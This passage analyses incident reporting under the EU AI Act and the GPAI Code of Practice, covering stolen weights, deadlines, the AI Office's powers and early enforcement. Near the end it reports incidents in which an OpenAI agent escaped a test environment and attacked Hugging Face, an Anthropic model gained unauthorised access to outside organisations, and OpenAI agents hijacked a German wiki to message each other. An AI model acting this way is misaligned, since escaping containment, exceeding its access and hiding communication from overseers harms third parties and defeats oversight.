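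The glossary further weakens the case that a theft must be reported. It says that where the Code uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, such as "serious incident", the Act's definition "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation. A signatory could therefore argue that Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines for events that are already serious incidents under the Act, and that a theft becomes one only when somebody uses the stolen model to cause harm. The measure's wording slightly supports this argument because it refers to cases in which the model's involvement "led to" a breach. That fits a model that escapes by itself, but not an ordinary theft, in which the model is stolen but doesn't cause the breach.

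One reply is that the theft is itself "serious harm to property", which the Act lists. The providers came close to conceding this in their position paper on the second draft. They asked the chairs to delete the measures on protecting stored weights because, they said, existing laws already protect the weights as intellectual property. Still, it is uncertain whether the Act's phrase covers intangible property, or harm that a provider suffers itself. The company also still has its copy of the model, and the main danger is what the thieves might do with the stolen one.

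A better reply is that the narrow reading makes the mention of weights almost pointless. The rest of the provision would still have an effect, such as shortening the deadline for reporting a cyberattack that damages property from 15 days to five. But the drafters probably would not have singled out stolen weights if they wanted reports only of thefts that had already caused a disaster. The Code also asks signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Act does not prevent companies from promising to report more than the law requires.

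On balance, a signatory should report the theft. One that kept quiet would be relying on a technicality and would gain little, because losing the weights would almost certainly undermine its safety case and force an update to the Model Report. But the narrow reading could delay the news by weeks, and a warning is most useful in the first days after a theft.

A provider that has not signed the Code has only the Act's definition to follow, and its argument for not reporting is much stronger. The AI Office could resolve most of this uncertainty with brief guidance saying that it considers stolen weights reportable. Signatories have already agreed to interpret the Code in line with such guidance. For other providers, it would at least show how the AI Office intends to read the Act.

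## How fast to report, and what the AI Office does next

Once a provider accepts that an event is a serious incident, it has to decide how quickly to tell the AI Office. The Act requires only that it report "without undue delay", and the European Commission's second draft of the Code didn't set a number of days either. Signatories would judge what counted as undue delay by how serious the incident was, whether it was ongoing, and whether the AI Office or anyone else could respond to it. These tests are sensible, but each company would have applied them to its own case, and its lawyers would probably have advised it to wait.

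### Deadlines graded by severity

The third draft introduced fixed deadlines. In their note on the change, the chairs wrote that stakeholders wanted clearer timelines and agreed that "a tiered reporting system may be appropriate", meaning shorter deadlines for more serious harm. The chairs did not name these stakeholders, and no rights or safety group appears to have publicly proposed specific deadlines.

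Objections from providers are just as hard to find. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, tech industry bodies singled out the third draft's rules on copyright, transparency and outside risk assessments. But *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the anonymous paper that took the providers' side, asked for the rules to cover only "confirmed" incidents. That could have delayed reports more than a longer deadline would have, because confirming what a model did can take weeks.

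The chairs adapted the deadlines from Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which sets a general limit of 15 days for high-risk AI systems. *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting* (Werner, 2025) describes the article's shorter limits of two and 10 days for more serious cases.

| | Third draft | Final Code | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
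| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 5 days | no separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, including rights breaches | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| What starts the clock | learning of the model's involvement (for cybersecurity, learning of the incident) | learning of the model's involvement | learning of the incident |

The Code is stricter than Article 73 about cybersecurity but more lenient about some breaches of fundamental rights. Article 73 also applies its two-day limit to a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The Code has no equivalent, so if a model discriminated against job applicants across Europe, its provider would have 15 days to report it, the same as for a single case.

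The third draft's 10-day limit covered "grave harm to a person's physical integrity", but in the final text it covers only deaths, so a provider has five more days to report that someone was left paralysed. The final text also drops the word "immediately" from all four deadlines, although signatories still promise to report without undue delay. But a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved now requires a report in every category, whereas the third draft did not mention suspicion for infrastructure or cybersecurity.

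### When the clock starts

Under Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident.

Suppose an electricity company uses a signatory's model to help manage its network, and part of the grid fails on 1 March. The company's engineers first blame a faulty software update. The signatory learns on 10 March that its model's output set off the failure, and reports it on 12 March, the last permitted day. The report complies with the Code even though it arrives 11 days after the failure, because the two-day deadline runs from when the signatory learns of its model's role. An update is due by 9 April, four weeks after the first report. If the incident is resolved on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June, 110 days after the failure.

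If the provider of a high-risk system had heard about the failure on 1 March, Article 73 would have required it to report the failure by 3 March. The reporting period can also start when the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident, before the provider knows about it.

The difference makes sense. The maker of a power-grid management system knows roughly who uses it and can investigate when a customer has a blackout. The provider of a general-purpose model may have millions of users and reads about accidents every day. If its reporting deadline ran from when it read about an accident, it would have to report events that had nothing to do with its model.

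But the rule gives more time to companies that monitor their models badly. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in an incident database, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI did not detect it for days. If the Code's five-day limit applied, it would not have started until OpenAI found out. Under the third draft, the reporting period for cybersecurity incidents would have started when OpenAI learned of the breach, even if it did not yet know that its own agent was responsible.

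Another uncertainty is when the deadline for reporting a suspicion starts. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, but the deadline runs from when the signatory becomes "aware of the involvement". A company could argue that it only had a suspicion, so no deadline applied yet. That reading would leave the duty to report suspicions without any deadline, so the deadline should probably run from the point of reasonable suspicion. The Code also allows delay in "exceptional circumstances" without saying what these are.

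A separate deadline for investigating would have dealt with most of this. For example, the Code could have given signatories a week after a credible tip about a death to decide whether their model was plausibly involved. The Code requires signatories to investigate serious incidents and provide suitable resources, but it doesn't say how soon they must start.

### Updates, final reports and records

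The first report can be short. It covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. A signatory that lacks some of this information notes the gap. The root cause analysis can wait, which makes a two-day deadline realistic.

Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has "adopted corrective measures" to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce related systemic risks, even if those measures have not worked. It sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so the final report on a difficult case might not arrive for years. Meanwhile, the signatory would have to write about 13 updates a year, which gives it a reason to fix the problem but also to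 declare it fixed too soon.

The record-keeping rules became much stricter. The second draft required signatories to keep their incident records for at least 12 months. Unnamed stakeholders found this too short, so the third draft raised it to 36 months, and the final Code requires at least five years. The period runs from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. This clearly helps anyone investigating harm that takes years to show, such as discrimination. But the requirement covers only information that the signatory gathered for its incident duties, so it does not require a company to keep every user's conversations for five years. Other EU laws may also limit what a company can keep.

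The European Commission's third draft let signatories report several similar incidents separately or together. The final Code still allows combined reports, but signatories must meet the deadlines for the first incident, so they can't wait for the last one in a series before reporting any.

The Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, three months after the duty took effect. Its fields follow the information listed in the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reported that the Commission hoped the form would make reporting more consistent and transparent. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, points out that the form lacks an expected field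 showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The omission is minor and easy to correct, but it could become a nuisance if one incident produces a dozen updates. No later guidance on the Code's deadlines appears to be public.

### Reports from users and outsiders

The start of the reporting period depends on what the signatory knows, so a message from a user or customer can trigger it. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, asked for accessible reporting channels for the public, which would therefore also affect how fast the AI Office hears of an incident.

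The drafters moved towards this request. The second and third drafts mentioned helping outsiders to report incidents only as one example of how a signatory might learn of them, but Measure 9.1 of the final Code made it compulsory. The help can still be minimal, because the measure does not oblige a signatory to create a reporting channel or to reply to people who report incidents.

OpenAI, for example, directs EU customers to an AI Act form for support requests and copyright complaints, and asks people to report security incidents separately. Neither channel is clearly meant for someone whose relative died after following a chatbot's advice.

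The AI Office has since opened its own reporting channels. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. These channels matter most when the provider has missed the harm or would prefer not to recognise it.

The whistleblower tool also partly meets a request from the chairs responsible for the Safety and Security chapter. In their July 2025 statement, they asked for a dedicated channel that allowed anonymous reports and gave whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including deadlines for a response. It is unclear whether the new tool offers all of this.

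### Why the Code could not promise a reply

No named group seems to have publicly asked for the AI Office to answer incident reports within a set time. The chairs' request for response deadlines comes closest, but it covers only whistleblowers. Still, in many of their demands, the groups assumed the regulator would act on the reports it received.

The chairs could not have used the Code to require the AI Office to respond, because the Code consists of promises by its signatories and the Commission is not one of them. The third draft had an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office, and the final text came with a statement from the chairs, but neither binds anyone. Only the EU's legislators could impose a duty to respond. They did so for high-risk systems in Article 73, which gives national authorities seven days to take "appropriate measures" after a company notifies them of a serious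 incident. Article 55 places no equivalent duty on the AI Office.

Instead, the Act gives the Commission powers that it can choose to use. They took effect in August 2026 as planned, since the Omnibus did not postpone them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The powers are in four articles:

- **Article 91:** the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider.
- **Article 92:** it can evaluate a model and demand access to it, for instance when the provider's answers are insufficient.
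- **Article 93:** it can require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Article 101:** it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers are strong enough to deal with almost any incident. In the grid example, the AI Office could demand the model's logs, test whether the model still made the same mistake, and require its provider to fix it. But if the AI Office did nothing, the electricity company could not point to a missed deadline, because the rules don't set one for the AI Office.

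A fixed deadline would have a drawback too, because it could force a small office to spend its time on routine replies while a serious case waited. It would be better for the AI Office to promise publicly to acknowledge every report and to decide quickly on the most serious ones, which it could do without a change in the law.

The AI Office would need more people. The chairs called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the whole team that implements the Act. They also wanted a foresight unit, because they had found it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Just before the enforcement powers took effect, The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for using them had 36 people, about one for every model that Soder and Prović had counted above the computing threshold a year earlier. These staff presumably also have to read Model Reports and write to providers,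 which leaves them less time for incident reports.

### The first reports and requests

Even so, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen did not say which companies had received requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

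The Commission's public tone hardened in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Regnier added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

In October Virkkunen spoke publicly about requests on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, links these requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were new or part of the August round.

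The AI Office received information, found it inadequate and asked for more, which is close to what critics of a passive regulator would want. But by early December 2026, it was not publicly known to have gone further by imposing a fine, restriction or recall under these rules.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty probably doesn't cover that incident, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but warn that the duty may not cover future incidents.

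The exemption is a serious obstacle to requiring a report when every model involved is unreleased, and the recital that mentions a model's "development" cannot override it. A company would find the exemption much harder to use if one of the models was already on the market. Signatories such as OpenAI would also find it harder to rely on, because the Code commits them to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack anyway, so the dispute matters most for future incidents that a company does not want to report.

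OpenAI has also filed a report on an incident in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* places the incident in the spring. Regnier confirmed that the Commission had the report and said that such documents are "not just a tick-box", but would not say when the report had arrived. Without that date and the date OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met a deadline.

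The Code doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect what they send to the AI Office. No named group appears to have asked for incident reports to be published. Demands for openness focused on other documents, and CAIDP complained that the third draft had undermined transparency in general.

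Publishing reports in full would be a mistake in many cases, because a good root cause analysis may explain exactly how to get past a model's safeguards. Companies would also write less candidly if they knew that journalists would read their reports. Neither objection applies to the basic facts. For each closed case, the AI Office could publish the type of harm and three dates: when the incident began, when the provider learned that its model was involved, and when the first report arrived. The reporting form already asks when the incident began, and the AI Office knows when it received the report.
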